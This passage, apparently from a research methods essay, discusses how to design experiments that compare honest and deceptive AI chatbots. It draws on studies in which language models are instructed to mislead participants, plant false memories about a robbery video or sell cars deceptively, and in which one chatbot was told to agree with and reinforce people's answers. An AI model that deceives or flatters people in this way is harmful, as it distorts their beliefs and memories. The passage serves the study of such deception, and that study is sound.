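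**Scripting every turn** gives the closest match for a whole conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery and then answered questions about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One mentioned where the robbers left their car, although they had arrived on foot. One chatbot only asked the questions in order. Another asked the same questions but used a language model to comment on each answer.

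People who used the scripted chatbot formed false memories on 26.8% of the misleading points, compared with 36.4% for people who used the chatbot that commented and 10.8% for people who had no interview. Measured against no interview, the scripted chatbot's effect was more than a third smaller. But the commenting chatbot also had instructions to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so the scripted one may have had less effect because it didn't agree with people, not because it couldn't adapt.

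Chan and colleagues did not include an honest interviewer, but one would be easy to write from their script. A researcher could keep all 25 questions and correct only the false detail in each of the five misleading ones, for instance by mentioning where the robbers walked up to the store.

A script can also allow for different replies. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a researcher in another room typed the chatbot's answers from a fixed script and a dialogue plan. That experiment compared emotional and logical appeals, but the same method could compare true and false ones.

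**Replaying a conversation** means showing the transcript of one person's conversation to someone else. One group of readers would see the original, and another would see a copy with the seller's false statements corrected. The buyer's words would be the same in both, but they might not make sense in the corrected copy. For example, it would be odd for the buyer to accept that the engine is fine just after the seller has described a fault.

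Experiments that replay true and false versions of a conversation are hard to find. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) has a related design, in which 200 people either discussed topics live on Telegram or read paragraphs their partner had written beforehand. This compares conversation with reading, but it doesn't test a replay because the paragraphs weren't transcripts.

**Matching the instructions** keeps the conversation natural. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this in their experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracy theories. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the comparison measures the whole effect of telling a sender to deceive, including every question that the deception provokes or prevents.

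Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, combined this option with fixed texts. They gave 180 people an article to read. Two groups then read a summary of it, one honest and one misleading. Two others discussed it with a chatbot, again one honest and one misleading, and a fifth group did neither. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

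The honest chatbot is a valuable control because subtracting its result from the misleading chatbot's removes the effect of discussing the article at all. Subtracting the same difference for the summaries then shows how much conversation adds to the effect of misinformation. With only 36 people in each group, this estimate would be imprecise.

A researcher can also make free conversations more alike without scripting them. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) describes a chatbot and a game that keep track of which target facts they have covered. Abdulhai and colleagues treat each feature of a house as something the seller can state truthfully, state falsely or omit. A researcher could combine the two ideas by giving honest and deceptive car sellers the same checklist, covering the engine, the brakes and the mileage. The sellers would then discuss the same subjects in different words.

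Covering the same facts is probably more important than matching length. In another experiment in *Just the Facts*, an instruction to be brief cut conversations from 1,226 words to 588 without making them detectably less persuasive. Belief fell by 13.8 points with the short conversations and 10.9 with the long ones. This comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so length may still have a smaller effect. When the model had to persuade people without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

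### Why selecting similar transcripts afterwards can bias the result

If researchers let the conversations run freely and then compare only the honest and deceptive transcripts that turned out alike, they select receivers as well as transcripts. Dropping the conversations where a model gave up has the same effect.

Suppose half of all car buyers are suspicious and half are trusting. After talking to a seller, they rate how likely the engine is to be sound.

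| | Suspicious buyers | Trusting buyers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading seller | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Honest seller | 15 | 25 | 20 |

The misleading seller raises belief by 45 points on average. Suppose every buyer asks the honest seller about the engine, because that seller has mentioned the fault, but only suspicious buyers ask the misleading one. A researcher who keeps only the transcripts with a question about the engine will compare suspicious buyers who met the misleading seller (average belief 50) with all buyers who met the honest one (20), and report an effect of 30 points. This is too small even for suspicious buyers, for whom the true effect is 35 points.

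Coppock (2019) discusses the same mistake in an experiment that emailed election officials questions about voter ID laws. The officials answered 70.5% of the emails from senders with White names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. The experimenters then compared how friendly the replies were, even though the sender's name had affected who replied. If the officials who would have replied only to a White name would have sent Latino senders curt answers, leaving them out makes the treatment of Latino senders look friendlier than it was. Montgomery and colleagues describe this kind of bias, which comes from selecting on a result of the treatment.

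People who leave a conversation early cause a similar problem. When *Just the Facts* compared conversations with single messages, 5.1% of people dropped out of the conversation and 0.8% dropped out after being assigned the single message. Counting all dropouts as unmoved made little difference to the results.

Selection is safe if it uses only what existed before random assignment, such as the receiver's first rating, the topic, or a pair of opening messages that a model had already written. Differences that arise later are better reported as results. If buyers ask a misleading seller fewer questions about the engine, that may be part of how the deception works.
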